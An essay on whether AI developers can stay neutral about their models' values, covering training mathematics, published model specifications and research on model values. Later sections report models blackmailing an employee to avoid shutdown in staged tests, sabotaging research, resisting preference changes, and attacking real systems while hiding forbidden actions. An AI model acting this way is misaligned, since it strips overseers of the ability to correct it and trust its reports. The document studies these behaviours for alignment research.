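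The argument from reasonable disagreement applies to companies of any size, at least where it concerns honesty. Anyone who offers to inform people misleads them by treating the morality of abortion as settled or the wrongness of slavery as an open question, even if they have no power to tax or punish. Equal respect probably requires less of a company than of a state, which acts in the name of all its citizens. But a company that advertises a chatbot for everyone has invited Leah's parents to expect fair treatment, and should provide it.

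These are reasons for user neutrality, and a company that acted on them would have to decide which ways of life are permissible and which questions are open.

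## Whether a developer can decline to give a model values

A company could reasonably doubt that a few thousand employees should decide what a chatbot tells hundreds of millions of people about loyalty, sex or God, and it might promise not to give its model any values.

Whether the company can keep that promise depends on what "values" means. Here, a model's values are the priorities that show up in what it recommends, refuses and does. A model can have such priorities whether or not it cares about anything, so the company can't keep its promise just by pointing out that software has no feelings.

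### Five ways to decline

A developer that declines to give its model values might be promising any of five things:

1. **No influence.** Nothing it does will affect the model's values.
2. **No intention.** It will affect them, but it won't aim at any in particular.
3. **No endorsement.** It won't claim that the values the model ends up with are right.
4. **No specification.** It won't write down what they should be.
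5. **Only uncontested values.** It will write down the ones nearly everybody shares and leave out the rest.

A developer can't train a model without influencing its values. A company that trains on every web page it can download has still chosen to have the model learn from people who post a lot online rather than people who don't, and it has to decide whether a joke copied on a thousand sites counts once or a thousand times. If the company makes fewer choices, the text has more influence on the model's values, and nobody has decided what the text should teach.

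A company can train a model without intending it to have particular values. It could choose training text for its breadth, reward replies for being clear, and not care where the model ends up on loyalty between friends. This is close to what Rawls called neutrality of aim. It gets harder to sustain once the company tests the model. If the model tells nine girls in ten to report the friend who stole the sweater, the company can still truthfully say it never meant this to happen. But it now has to decide whether to release the model anyway, just as a drug company that learns of a pill's unintended side effects has to decide whether to sell it.

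A developer can easily decline to endorse what its model says. When a user presses the model to pick a side, OpenAI's Model Spec of October 27 (2025) asks it to remind the user that its answer doesn't necessarily reflect its developer's view. The reminder doesn't change the advice the user gets.

A developer can also release a model without writing a specification. ChatGPT had been answering moral questions for about a year and a half when OpenAI published its first Model Spec in May 2024. If a company has no specification, even a private one, its raters rely on their own ideas of a good answer, much as teachers without an honor code each decide what counts as cheating. OpenAI argues that written rules let people outside the company tell whether a behavior they dislike is a mistake or a policy. It adds that if the only rule is to be helpful and safe, people can't debate what the model should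 refuse, and the model is left to decide. It would do so using priorities it had absorbed from its training, as Ruth judged her grades by a love of softball she never chose.

Specifying only uncontested values is the most attractive of the five. The company might write that the model should be honest and kind and shouldn't help anyone make nerve gas, and say nothing about abortion. But it still has to decide which values are uncontested and what happens when they conflict. With the girl, honesty might favor warning her at once that covering for a thief could get her into trouble, while kindness might favor letting her talk first. The model will also say something when a user asks about abortion, and if the document doesn't cover the subject, the training text and the raters will determine the answer. The company could add a rule to describe both sides, but some people would contest that rule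 too.

### Why training selects values

The main argument against maker neutrality concerns post-training:

1. Post-training makes some answers more likely than others.
2. Users ask about moral matters, and the possible answers reflect different priorities.
3. Making one of these answers more likely makes the model more likely to act on the priorities behind it.
4. The developer decides how to rank the answers, or who will rank them.
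5. So the developer selects some of the model's values.

Raters can make moral judgments without thinking of them that way. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. OpenAI wants the model to write the plan and counts it as a violation if the reply dwells on whether the business is ethical. A rater who believes selling cigarettes is wrong might prefer the reply that raises the ethical questions. Even a rater told to judge only helpfulness has to decide whether raising them is helpful.

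A developer might try to avoid favoring any of these priorities by giving every moral answer the same score. In one standard training method, the developer looks for the model with the highest average score after subtracting a penalty, scaled by a number β, for moving away from the starting model. In the ideal solution, training multiplies the odds of answer A over answer B by e^((a − b)/β), where a and b are their scores. If the scores are equal, this factor is 1, so the odds stay as they were in the starting model.

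Suppose the starting model is four times as likely to tell the girl to report her friend as to ask her what she thinks she owes the friend. Equal scores multiply the odds by 1, so the odds stay at four to one. Scoring the replies equally therefore preserves whatever slant the text produced. To make the two replies equally likely, the company has to score the less common one about 1.4β higher. Real training only approximates this formula, but the company still has to choose between neutral scoring and neutral answers.

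A developer could instead train the model to refuse all moral questions. OpenAI rejected this in 2025, writing that refusing to discuss a polarizing topic is "itself a form of agenda" because it implicitly endorses the status quo. That is too strong as a general claim, since a dentist who won't discuss gun control isn't endorsing the present gun laws. But it holds for OpenAI's example. A model that won't say what happened at Tiananmen Square in 1989 helps Chinese censors, whatever its developer intended. A developer that chose refusal would also have to decide whether the tobacco plan was a moral question.

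The third step is the weakest, because a model may learn something other than what the raters had in mind, such as a soothing tone instead of respect for the girl's judgment. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. So the argument shows that a developer selects values in roughly the way a school board selects a curriculum. The board has to choose one, but the pupils may not learn what it intended.

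### What the objections leave the developer to decide

A developer could accept the whole argument and reply that influence is not endorsement. A philosophy teacher can give an A to an essay defending a view she rejects. The reply is correct, and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, provided two clear examples in 2025. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers to the political right*, an employee acting alone added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa to the standing instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, and Grok repeated the idea in public. In July, after xAI told it to be "politically incorrect," Grok praised Hitler. xAI disabled the warning, apologized for the praise of Hitler, and temporarily withdrew the instruction behind it. The company plainly didn't endorse either result, but it still had to decide whether to leave Grok as it was,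 as it would have with a less embarrassing result.

Another reply is that the raters or the public choose the values. In early 2025, OpenAI was running pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behavior and its proposed rules. It said their comments had led to some changes but did not yet reflect broad perspectives.

A company that relies on raters has to decide how to treat disagreement among them. Suppose 60 of 100 raters want the model to tell the girl to report the theft, and 40 want it to leave the decision to her. The scores that fit this split differ by ln(60/40), or about 0.41. If both replies started out equally likely and β is 1, the trained model will tell her to report the theft 60 percent of the time, matching the raters' split. If β is 0.1, it will do so about 98 percent of the time. A technical setting that the raters have probably never heard of can therefore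 turn a modest majority into near unanimity.

The objection that a developer can leave a model's values to its raters is partly right. Election officials decide who may vote and how to count the ballots, but they don't pick the winner. Similarly, a company that faithfully followed its raters would choose the raters and the procedure but leave much of the content of the model's values to them. It would still have to decide what to do if most of them thought, for example, that wives should obey their husbands.

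Releasing a base model is the best way to escape the argument, because a developer that does no post-training ranks no answers. It can honestly say that it intended no particular values and wrote no specification, though it did choose the training text and decide to let others have the model. But a base model may not answer the girl's question, so a company will usually train it further before offering it to the public. That company then ranks answers, and the argument applies to it instead.

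Finally, the developer could let each user set the values. This works well for many questions. Leah could ask for advice within Jewish law, and a Lutheran could ask for something different. The model could help Leah plan a Friday without anyone at the company deciding whether God commanded the Sabbath.

Most people never adjust the settings, though, so the company has to choose the defaults. It also has to choose how the chatbot responds when a user's values affect somebody else. If Neil tells his chatbot that he values dominance and wants twenty nicknames that will make Paul cry, a company that has the chatbot follow Neil's settings has taken his side against Paul, who has no say in them.

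A user's values also aren't always clear. A man furious with his sister may want help with a cruel email that he will regret by morning. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes new guidance on such cases, under which the model may raise considerations that would help the user reflect, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user will decide as a decision already made. This is sensible, and it comes close to what Raths wanted from teachers. It also means that OpenAI has decided for users how much weight to give to what they want now and what they would want on reflection.

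### What the developers have written

OpenAI has grown less wary of persuasion since its first Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from May 8, 2024, lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the model's defaults. Another default is to encourage fairness and kindness, so even the first draft contained values. By October 2025, OpenAI wanted the model to argue for taxes if a user said that taxes were bad and challenged it to change his mind.

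Under the heading "Seek the truth together," the 2025 version says the model must never steer users toward an agenda of its own. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance, but if she asks whether slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that slavery is wrong. OpenAI explains that an assistant's goal is "to assist humanity, not to shape it." It makes an exception for violations of fundamental human rights, a standard closer to the political criterion for settled questions than to Hand's epistemic one.

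OpenAI's examples still involve many value judgments. In one, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. OpenAI rejects a reply that recommends adoption on ethical grounds, because its moralistic tone might alienate people with valid reasons to choose a breeder. Some animal advocates would object that the question is settled and that OpenAI is wrong to treat it as open.

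In another OpenAI example, a user isn't sure she still likes her boyfriend and asks whether to break up with him. The approved reply, which could have come from a values clarification workshop, tells her "Only you can decide what's right for you" and asks what was happening when her feelings began to change. OpenAI rejects a reply that simply tells her to leave him. Leah might think her parents or her rabbi should have a say in whom she marries, and she could object that the approved reply assumes otherwise. Users can't override the section containing this example, though they can override the rule against taking sides on euthanasia.

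OpenAI's fixed rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one against helping with weapons of mass destruction. Within those rules, OpenAI gives businesses broad latitude. A business can have the model argue against affirmative action, and its customers may not know about the instruction. OpenAI trusts that companies that restrict their users too heavily will lose out to competitors. Leaving this to competition relies on a view of markets that not everyone shares.

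OpenAI declines to give its models one value, the goal of benefiting humanity. In March 2026 it wrote that this is the company's goal and that it doesn't want models to pursue it on their own. It argued that training them to obey only the instructions it considered good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." Having models follow instructions by default leaves OpenAI less to judge, although it still judges which instructions they should refuse. In the same article, it accepts the selection argument's main point, writing of ethics that "Intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make."

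The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. OpenAI organized it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human values so they can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. Businesses and users still direct the model only within boundaries OpenAI sets, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

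The rule on taking sides is now somewhat looser. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI's models can take a side when asked but should otherwise approach questions objectively. She also reports that OpenAI admits its models don't yet fully follow the rulebook.

OpenAI's approach fits only one of the five ways to decline, specifying uncontested values, and fits it imperfectly. Mowshowitz thinks few people would disagree with the five values but notes that they often conflict, so the substance is in the trade-offs. He also complains that OpenAI removed a section telling the model to love humanity and described this as removing style guidance, because he doesn't think loving humanity is a matter of style. If he is right, a developer can change a model's values while believing it is only changing style.

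xAI has announced a shorter list of values than OpenAI. Musk describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking." In May 2025, according to *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts*, the company told Grok to be extremely skeptical and to stick only to its "core beliefs of truth-seeking and neutrality." Hardly anyone opposes truth, so this too is an attempt to specify only uncontested values.

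But seeking the truth requires deciding which sources to believe. Fortune (2025) reported that by July, xAI was instructing Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were substantiated. PolitiFact notes that Musk had spent weeks promising to overhaul Grok, which he accused of repeating what the traditional media said.

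The New York Times tested how xAI's changing instructions affected Grok by asking it 41 political questions under different versions of them. According to The Decoder's summary, by July 11 the changes had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, though it still leaned left on social topics such as abortion. A business version that ran without these instructions gave much more neutral answers.

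One question was whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016. In May, Grok said it couldn't answer without neutral statistics. In July, it said the left was associated with more violent incidents. Musk had earlier complained about Grok's statement that right-wing violence tended to be more deadly, a claim that several studies support. One side can have more incidents and the other more deaths, so a commitment to truth doesn't determine which count to mention.

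The test concerns xAI's instructions in the summer of 2025, so it doesn't show how Grok answers now. It does show that a company can profess neutrality while deliberately changing its model's political answers. Musk may sincerely have thought he was correcting a bias, as people who make such corrections usually do. A user therefore learns little from the word "neutral" unless the company also explains how it judges bias. In the instructions reproduced in *GROK 4 NEW Jul 13 2025* (2025), xAI even told the model to trust its "own knowledge and values" when someone asked about its identity or preferences, so by then the company was assuming that Grok had values.

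Anthropic doesn't decline in any of the five ways. It published its current constitution for Claude on January 21, 2026, and calls it a description of its "intentions for Claude's values and behavior." Mor, Abend and colleagues describe it in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* as an 84-page document that aims to instill values partly by explaining the reasons for them. According to Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026), the company is betting that training a model to reason about values, as well as to follow guardrails, will be safer and more durable than racing to release products faster. The guardrails include a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic says the constitution covers its general-access models but that some specialized models don't fully fit it.

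The explanations in Anthropic's constitution recall Kohlberg's defense of his teachers, who gave pupils reasons they could reject. But *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the company also uses the constitution to rank responses in training. Like a pupil graded for agreeing with the teacher's reasons, a model trained this way may agree because the reasons are good or because agreement was rewarded, and an observer would have trouble telling which.

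Anthropic openly chooses its model's values, and restraint toward users is one of its choices. In its August 2026 instructions for Claude Opus 5, which Willison (2026) quotes, the company asks for a fair and accurate account of political topics "rather than sharing personal opinions."

Open-weight releases come closer to giving up control. When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, other people can run the model on their own computers and change it. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe two such models released on August 5, 2025, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, designed for teams that want to customize them. These were reasoning models that could already use other software, not base models, so OpenAI had ranked many of their answers before anyone could download them. A team that wants different values can retrain the models, but a team that only wants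 a cheap coding assistant will probably keep the values they came with. The release fits none of the five ways to decline very well, because OpenAI gave up control over later changes after it had already made choices in training.

### How far the comparison with schools goes

A developer has much more control over a model than a teacher has over a pupil. Children come to school with opinions already formed, and their parents and friends continue to influence them. That may be one reason why a few hours of values clarification seldom changed anything that evaluators measured. Post-training acts directly on the model, and a developer can continue it until the model's answers change. The weak results in schools are therefore no reason to think that a developer's choices will have little effect.

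The regress argument applies better to models. Ruth needed some values to start with, and so does a model, which gets them from its training text instead of a family. That text includes writing by hospice nurses and internet trolls, in whatever proportions the company happened to collect. A teacher who held back could hope that somebody at home was teaching the child not to steal, but a developer has less reason to hope that the training text will do this, which strengthens the case for choosing the model's values.

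Parents' claims over their children's upbringing also gave schools one of their best reasons for restraint. When Vicki Frost objected to her daughter's school reader, she had a claim to raise the girl in her own faith. Nobody has a comparable claim over Grok or Claude. Users and citizens may deserve a say because these models affect them. That is a reason to consult them, but a company still has to choose some values before it can ask people what they think of those values.

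Another difference is that children have their own claim to autonomy. Callan thought they had a right not to grow up servile. Mowshowitz reports that the current Model Spec requires the model to support human attempts to correct it or shut it down, while letting it flag disagreements. A school that raised children on those terms would do them a terrible wrong. A company that can't yet verify what its model values has a good reason to want a way to correct it, and if the model has no interests, training it this way wrongs nobody. The charge of indoctrination then doesn't apply to the training itself, although it still applies if the model bypasses its users' judgment.

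Nobody knows for certain whether models have interests. If they do, the charge applies again, but it doesn't justify the maker staying neutral. Letting web pages determine a model's values would respect its autonomy no more than letting television raise a child respects the child's. It would be better to give the model reasons for its values and invite its objections. Anthropic lists "several Claude models" among the constitution's authors, much as Kohlberg's Cluster School gave its pupils votes. But those pupils had grown up elsewhere, and they used their votes to resist their teachers over drugs. Anthropic had trained the models it consulted, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the rules are good. Their criticisms could still be useful.

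The objection to covert teaching is stronger when a model has many users. OpenAI already referred to hundreds of millions of users in 2025. If a slight slant changed the mind of one user in a thousand, a model with 300 million users would change 300,000 minds, all in the same direction. Having so many users also makes it riskier for a company to decide which questions are settled, because its mistakes reach all of them at once.

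Warnock's objection to neutral teachers is weaker when applied to a chatbot with many users, at least on open questions. She wanted pupils to watch an adult draw a conclusion from evidence. A pupil with a dozen teachers can watch several of them reach different conclusions, while the users of one chatbot would mostly see the same one. A model can also argue well for each side whenever anyone asks, which most teachers can't do. On a settled question, such as whether Neil should torment Paul, her objection still holds, and a model that hedged would repeat its mistake with a very large number of users.

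Some of the people in that class are children. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 in December 2025, reasoning that teenagers benefit from clearer boundaries. The comparison with schools is closest for these users, because the girl with the shoplifting friend may be fourteen and asking a chatbot a question she would once have asked a teacher.

A published specification is more valuable for a model than for a classroom, because a worried parent can meet a teacher but nobody can sit in on hundreds of millions of conversations. It also helps people follow changes. OpenAI announced at least five updates to its Model Spec between September 2025 and October 2026, and when a company retrains a model to match an update, the change reaches every user of that model.

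Developers have one large advantage over schools, because they can test the same model under different conditions. Vodhanel could not see how a child who had received an hour of values clarification would have answered without it, so she had to compare groups of children and hope they were alike. The Times reporters could put the same questions to the same model with different instructions. Answers to 41 survey questions don't reveal everything about a model's values, but a developer can run thousands of such comparisons before releasing a model. A company that says it doesn't know what values its model has picked up could at least partly find out, at modest expense.

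## What values models acquire with and without a specification

A model will have values even if its developer gives them no thought. Researchers have tried to measure these values and find out where they come from. If a developer writes down the values it wants, the model may still act on them in some situations but not others.

### What a base model picks up from its text

In 2021, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues got access to an early version of GPT-3, before OpenAI had done much to shape its answers. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (2026), they describe using it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophy from several countries. They chose passages whose values might clash with those most Americans report, ran each English passage six times, and decided as a group whether each summary had kept the original's values. That version of GPT-3 no longer exists,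 so their results are a historical record.

One passage came from an Australian firearms law that calls gun ownership a privilege conditional on public safety. Of the six summaries, four kept this idea reasonably well and one blamed the Greens party. The other warned that the law would lead to "the end of the right to self-defense" and urged Australians to have their representatives vote against it. Johnson and colleagues compare this with the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire about people's beliefs, in which 28 percent of Americans but only 5 percent of Australians said they had carried a weapon for security.

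GPT-3 did worse with other passages. Simone de Beauvoir mocked the sort of man who wants a woman to resist him just enough to make winning her satisfying. Only three of nine summaries kept her criticism, and one replaced it with the claim that women find nice men boring and want dangerous ones. The team also generated twenty summaries of a 2015 speech in which Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, defended admitting refugees. Six were faithful and ten changed the speech's values, including one that supported limiting immigration.

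Johnson and colleagues conclude that GPT-3 had an "American accent," because about 93 percent of its training text was in English and much of that was American. The summary of the gun law fits this explanation well. The other examples are less clear, since plenty of Germans wanted to limit immigration in 2015, and a model that misses irony will misread de Beauvoir wherever its training text came from. Johnson and colleagues call their examples illustrative rather than representative. Summaries of American passages on the same subjects would help distinguish an American slant from poor summarizing.

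Still, a model that nobody had deliberately taught any politics sometimes produced a call to political action when asked for a summary. A base model imitates whoever might have written the next sentence, and after the text of a gun law, that might be a civil servant or an angry lobbyist. Its values are more like those of a crowd than those of one person, and a user who asks only once can't tell which member of the crowd the model is imitating.

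### What post-training adds

After post-training, a model behaves more like a single character than a crowd of them. In *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, Bladon and Bent (2026) compared seven base models, from three Western and four Chinese companies, with the assistants those companies made from them.

Bladon and Bent gave the models short stories about conflicts between two countries. In one, a country shoots down a military aircraft that has entered its airspace, killing the crew. One government claims a navigation error and the other says the intrusion was deliberate. The model had to choose which country acted more justifiably and, separately, which acted less justifiably. They swapped the countries' roles and the order of their names, and based their main results on the 31 of 79 stories for which the two questions usually produced consistent answers.

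Six of the seven base models were close to neutral about China. Post-training caused the clearest change in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The base model was about as likely to side with China as against it, while the finished assistant favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. In all three Western companies' models, post-training cut the odds of siding with China by a factor of between two and eight. Every model except Yi, a Chinese model that moved slightly against China, moved in the direction one would guess from its developer's home country.

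Bladon and Bent's title attributes the effect to the humans rather than the data, which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. Seven coin tosses would split at least as unevenly as six to one about an eighth of the time. A second test that accounts for the size of each shift gives stronger support. But Qwen's shift is much larger than the other Chinese models', and it was the only one to end up clearly on China's side. One of the six, GLM, started from a supposed base model that may already have had some training as an assistant. All seven models were small by current standards.

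The neutral base models are harder to interpret. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have leanings that a choice between A and B doesn't reveal. The GPT-3 summaries suggest how this could happen. A model that reproduces the views of a crowd evenly divided about China will look neutral on average, even if hardly anyone in the crowd is neutral. Post-training may then have favored some of these views over others rather than created a new preference. The practical conclusion for a developer is much the same either way, because the choices Alibaba made after finishing the base model made a large difference, whether or not anyone there intended it.

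Answers from the French model Mistral disfavored France when Bladon and Bent asked in English and mildly favored it when they asked in French. However, Mistral usually didn't answer the English questions with either of the letters offered, so this result is unreliable.

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) used more natural questions. They asked 19 models to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, such as Edward Snowden, in up to six languages. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how favorably the writer seemed to view the person, so no model had to state its own opinion.

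Buyl and colleagues found that Chinese models working in Chinese rated Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders much more favorably than American models working in English did. The American models rated Hong Kong's opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favorably. This comparison doesn't separate the effect of the company's country from the effect of the language, but the study also found differences between regions when it averaged over languages.

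The results give weaker support to the title of their paper, which suggests that a model takes after the particular people who made it. Google's Gemini was more favorable to people associated with equality and environmentalism, and xAI's Grok to people associated with national sovereignty, which matches the companies' reputations. But the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled Grok, while Meta's resembled Gemini, a grouping that few people who follow these companies would have predicted from their founders' politics. Buyl and colleagues didn't survey the companies' employees, and they say they didn't try to identify what caused the differences.

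According to Tunguz (2026) in *AI Worldviews*, The Economist gave 25 models the World Values Survey in June 2026. The magazine placed them on a map with two axes, one running from traditional and religious values to secular ones and the other from concern with survival to concern with self-expression. Most of the models landed in the self-expression half, and The Economist said in its headline that their values were very different from most people's.

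Yet the models also differed a lot from each other, and these differences didn't closely follow which company made them. OpenAI's GPT-4o and the Chinese company DeepSeek's R1 were almost identical, while R1 and a later DeepSeek model, V4 Flash, were at opposite ends of the religious and secular axis. Tunguz, an investor, attributes the models' similarities to shared training text and similar raters, and their differences to later training choices. His guess is reasonable, but the survey alone can't confirm it.

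A model isn't necessarily worse because its values differ from most people's. If most people in a country approved of beating children, a developer should hope its model disagreed. But Leah, who keeps the Sabbath because God commanded it, might well worry about asking for advice from a model that treats self-expression as the natural purpose of life, particularly if nobody at the company chose to give it that view.

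### How post-training narrows the range of answers

Post-training can also reduce the variety of a model's answers without moving them toward any country or party. Sorensen (2025), in the doctoral dissertation *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that the usual methods of training models to follow instructions made them worse at adopting a particular person's judgments from examples and at matching how opinions are spread across a group of people. The trained models also tended to repeat one answer to questions that have many good answers.

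In the earlier calculation about raters, for example, an ordinary training setting turned a 60 percent majority into near unanimity, even though no one wanted to silence the minority.

It isn't always bad for a model to give everyone the same answer. Everyone who asks for the boiling point of water should get the same one, and many people would rather have a model's best advice than advice drawn at random from a population. But a developer that skips the specification to leave room for many views may end up with a model that expresses only one anyway.

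Keeping the base model would preserve more variety, but Sorensen notes that base models follow instructions poorly, which makes them less usable. He therefore built a training method around more than 40 datasets that called for varied answers. Some contained individual people's judgments, so the model had to infer from examples whose view to predict. The method made models better at following instructions and preserved more of the variety. So developers can avoid some of the narrowing if someone decides that variety is worth training for.

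### Consistent preferences that nobody wrote down

A model might give slanted answers without having an organized set of values. Its opinion of gun laws, for instance, might be unrelated to its opinion of Snowden. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models to see how well each one's preferences fit together. They wrote 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and repeatedly asked each model which of two it preferred.

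One test was whether the models' preferences went in circles. A model that prefers a parrot to a bicycle, the bicycle to fifty dollars, and the fifty dollars to the parrot has no coherent ranking of the three. Random choices would produce circles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in fewer than 1 percent.

Mazeika and colleagues then gave each outcome a score that varied around an average μ with variance σ². They fitted μ and σ² so that the chance of a model preferring x to y was Φ((μx − μy)/√(σx² + σy²)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two outcomes with the same average are equally likely to be preferred, and the chance of preferring the one with the higher average rises as the gap grows. These scores predicted larger models' choices better than smaller models' choices. They also partly predicted answers to open questions, such as which painting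 the model would save from a burning museum. On these questions, the largest models named their highest-scoring option more than 60 percent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues calculated that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. They add that the model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly. It is very unlikely that anyone at OpenAI wanted either preference.

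The ten-to-one figure needs careful interpretation because it depends on how the researchers turned choices into exchange rates. They assumed that the value of saving N people from a country is a·ln(N) + b, where a measures how strongly the model responds to the number of people and b measures how much it favors that country. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(Δb/a), where Δb is the difference between their b values. With a difference of 0.23, the rate is about 1.3 to 1 when a is 1, but 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. A model that slightly favors one country and barely responds to the number of people will therefore seem to value another nationality's lives far less. Ignoring the number of people would also be a serious fault, but a different one from having contempt for Americans.

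Other critics question what such tests measure. Buyl and colleagues avoided direct questions because a model's answers can change with the wording or the order of the options. Mazeika and colleagues reduced this problem by reversing the order and varying the wording. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that many studies measure political bias as distance from a supposedly neutral point, whereas political scientists infer ideology from the pattern of someone's positions. Mazeika and colleagues looked at such patterns and found that most models clustered on the left, but they placed the models by comparing them with politicians whose views another language model had simulated.

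It is also unclear why a forced choice should reveal a model's real values when its ordinary answer does not. If GPT-4o says that all lives matter equally whenever it isn't forced to choose, that is also evidence about its values. The forced choices matter most if they predict what a model does. The museum question is a start, but a more informative test would be whether a model that helped dispatch ambulances treated callers differently by nationality.

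Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences grew more alike as the models became more capable, and they suspect overlapping training text is the reason. Bladon and Bent found that post-training made models from different countries less alike. The two results don't strictly conflict, because models could grow more alike in their other preferences and still disagree about China. Bladon and Bent have better evidence about cause because they compared models before and after post-training, but they did so for only one political subject.

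The larger models in Mazeika and colleagues' study were also less favorable toward having their preferences changed later. The researchers do not claim that these models would resist retraining, but a developer that plans to leave its model's values alone and correct problems afterward has a reason to check first whether the model would resist.

### What happens when the developer states its values

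Mazeika and colleagues also tried to replace a model's preferences with chosen ones. They used census data to invent a varied group of American citizens, simulated an assembly in which these citizens gave their preferences, and trained the model to match them. The model's political bias fell, even on questions outside the training. The experiment shows that a developer can move a model toward a stated target, but because no actual citizens took part, it doesn't show that the public would have chosen that target.

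A harder test is whether a model keeps to its stated values when the situation changes. Anthropic had a reason to check this because, in an earlier set of tests using fictional scenarios, models from several companies sometimes did terrible things to keep working toward their goals. In one scenario, a model with access to a company's email learns that an employee called Kyle is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models threatened to expose the affair.

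*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) investigates why Anthropic's own models did this. It concludes that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations with users, so it hadn't taught the model how to behave when working on its own with software tools. In that setting, the model seemed to fall back on what its original training text had taught it to expect of an AI, and a lot of that text was science fiction.

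Two results support this explanation. The model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the training had attached good behavior to the name. It behaved better after the researchers trained it on invented stories about admirable AIs, although none of the stories was about blackmail. If the explanation is right, the model drew on fiction about rogue machines in the one area where Anthropic had neglected to teach it how to act.

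The researchers then compared ways of closing the gap, using an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over three kinds of staged temptation: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

| Extra training | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
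| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Examples of an AI advising users about the users' own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

The most surprising result is in the second row, where training the model on about ten thousand examples of an AI doing the right thing in almost the same situation barely improved its behavior. It improved far more when the examples explained why the AI acted as it did. Kutasov and colleagues think that teaching the principles behind good behavior can work better than demonstrating it, though doing both seems to work best.

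The last row matters most for anyone writing a specification. In these examples, a person has a dilemma, such as whether to get around a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the AI gives thoughtful advice. The dilemma of the girl with the shoplifting friend would be a suitable example. The AI has no tools and faces no temptation in these conversations, yet training on them reduced its own misconduct in situations where it had tools and faced temptation.

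Much of the benefit here depended on Anthropic's written constitution. Claude drafted each piece of advice and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in view. When the researchers left out the rewriting step, the misbehavior rate went back up to 19 percent. The unrevised advice discussed ethics too, so discussing ethics can't be the whole reason for the benefit. But the rewriting may have changed the reasons, the tone and the general quality of the answers all at once, so it's hard to say which made the difference.

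Training on close copies of the test lowered misbehavior on the test but did not improve results on separate automated audits covering a wider range of misconduct. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such copies, and the model hardly ever resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not been trained on them. A developer that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. In the 1920s, Hartshorne and May similarly found that honesty in one situation was a poor predictor of honesty in another.

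Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the constitution doesn't mention the scenario. In a related experiment, the benefits of training on such documents lasted through later training in which the researchers rewarded good behavior. Documents taught the constitution's contents better than conversations did, perhaps because a model learns most of its facts from documents.

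Even then, training didn't fully instill the values. Models trained this way gave different answers depending on whether the researchers asked what Claude believes or what "you" believe. The gap persisted in Claude Opus 4.5, whose training had drawn on these lessons. Similarly, a pupil may be able to recite the school's code of honor but still speak of it as belonging to the school.

These are Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly in invented situations. Kutasov and colleagues say they can't rule out harmful behavior that their tests miss, and that they don't fully understand why some of the methods work. The experiments also concern blackmail and sabotage, which almost everyone condemns, so they don't show that a model can do as well at learning a contested value, such as how much to defer to a teenager's judgment about her friend.

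### Whether stated values carry over

Seven months later, another Anthropic researcher, Lindsey (2026), gave a gloomier assessment in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He wrote that alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developer intends, "often generalizes poorly," and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also wrote that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take.

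Lindsey and Kutasov can both be right. Kutasov and colleagues compared different kinds of training and found that some carried over to new situations and some did not. Their first attempt failed, though most people would have expected it to work, and that failure supports Lindsey's view. Lindsey was also writing about later, more capable models. He reports that one of them, Claude Mythos 5.2, is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This makes it harder to tell whether such a model does the right thing for the intended reason or because it has worked out what the developer wants to see.

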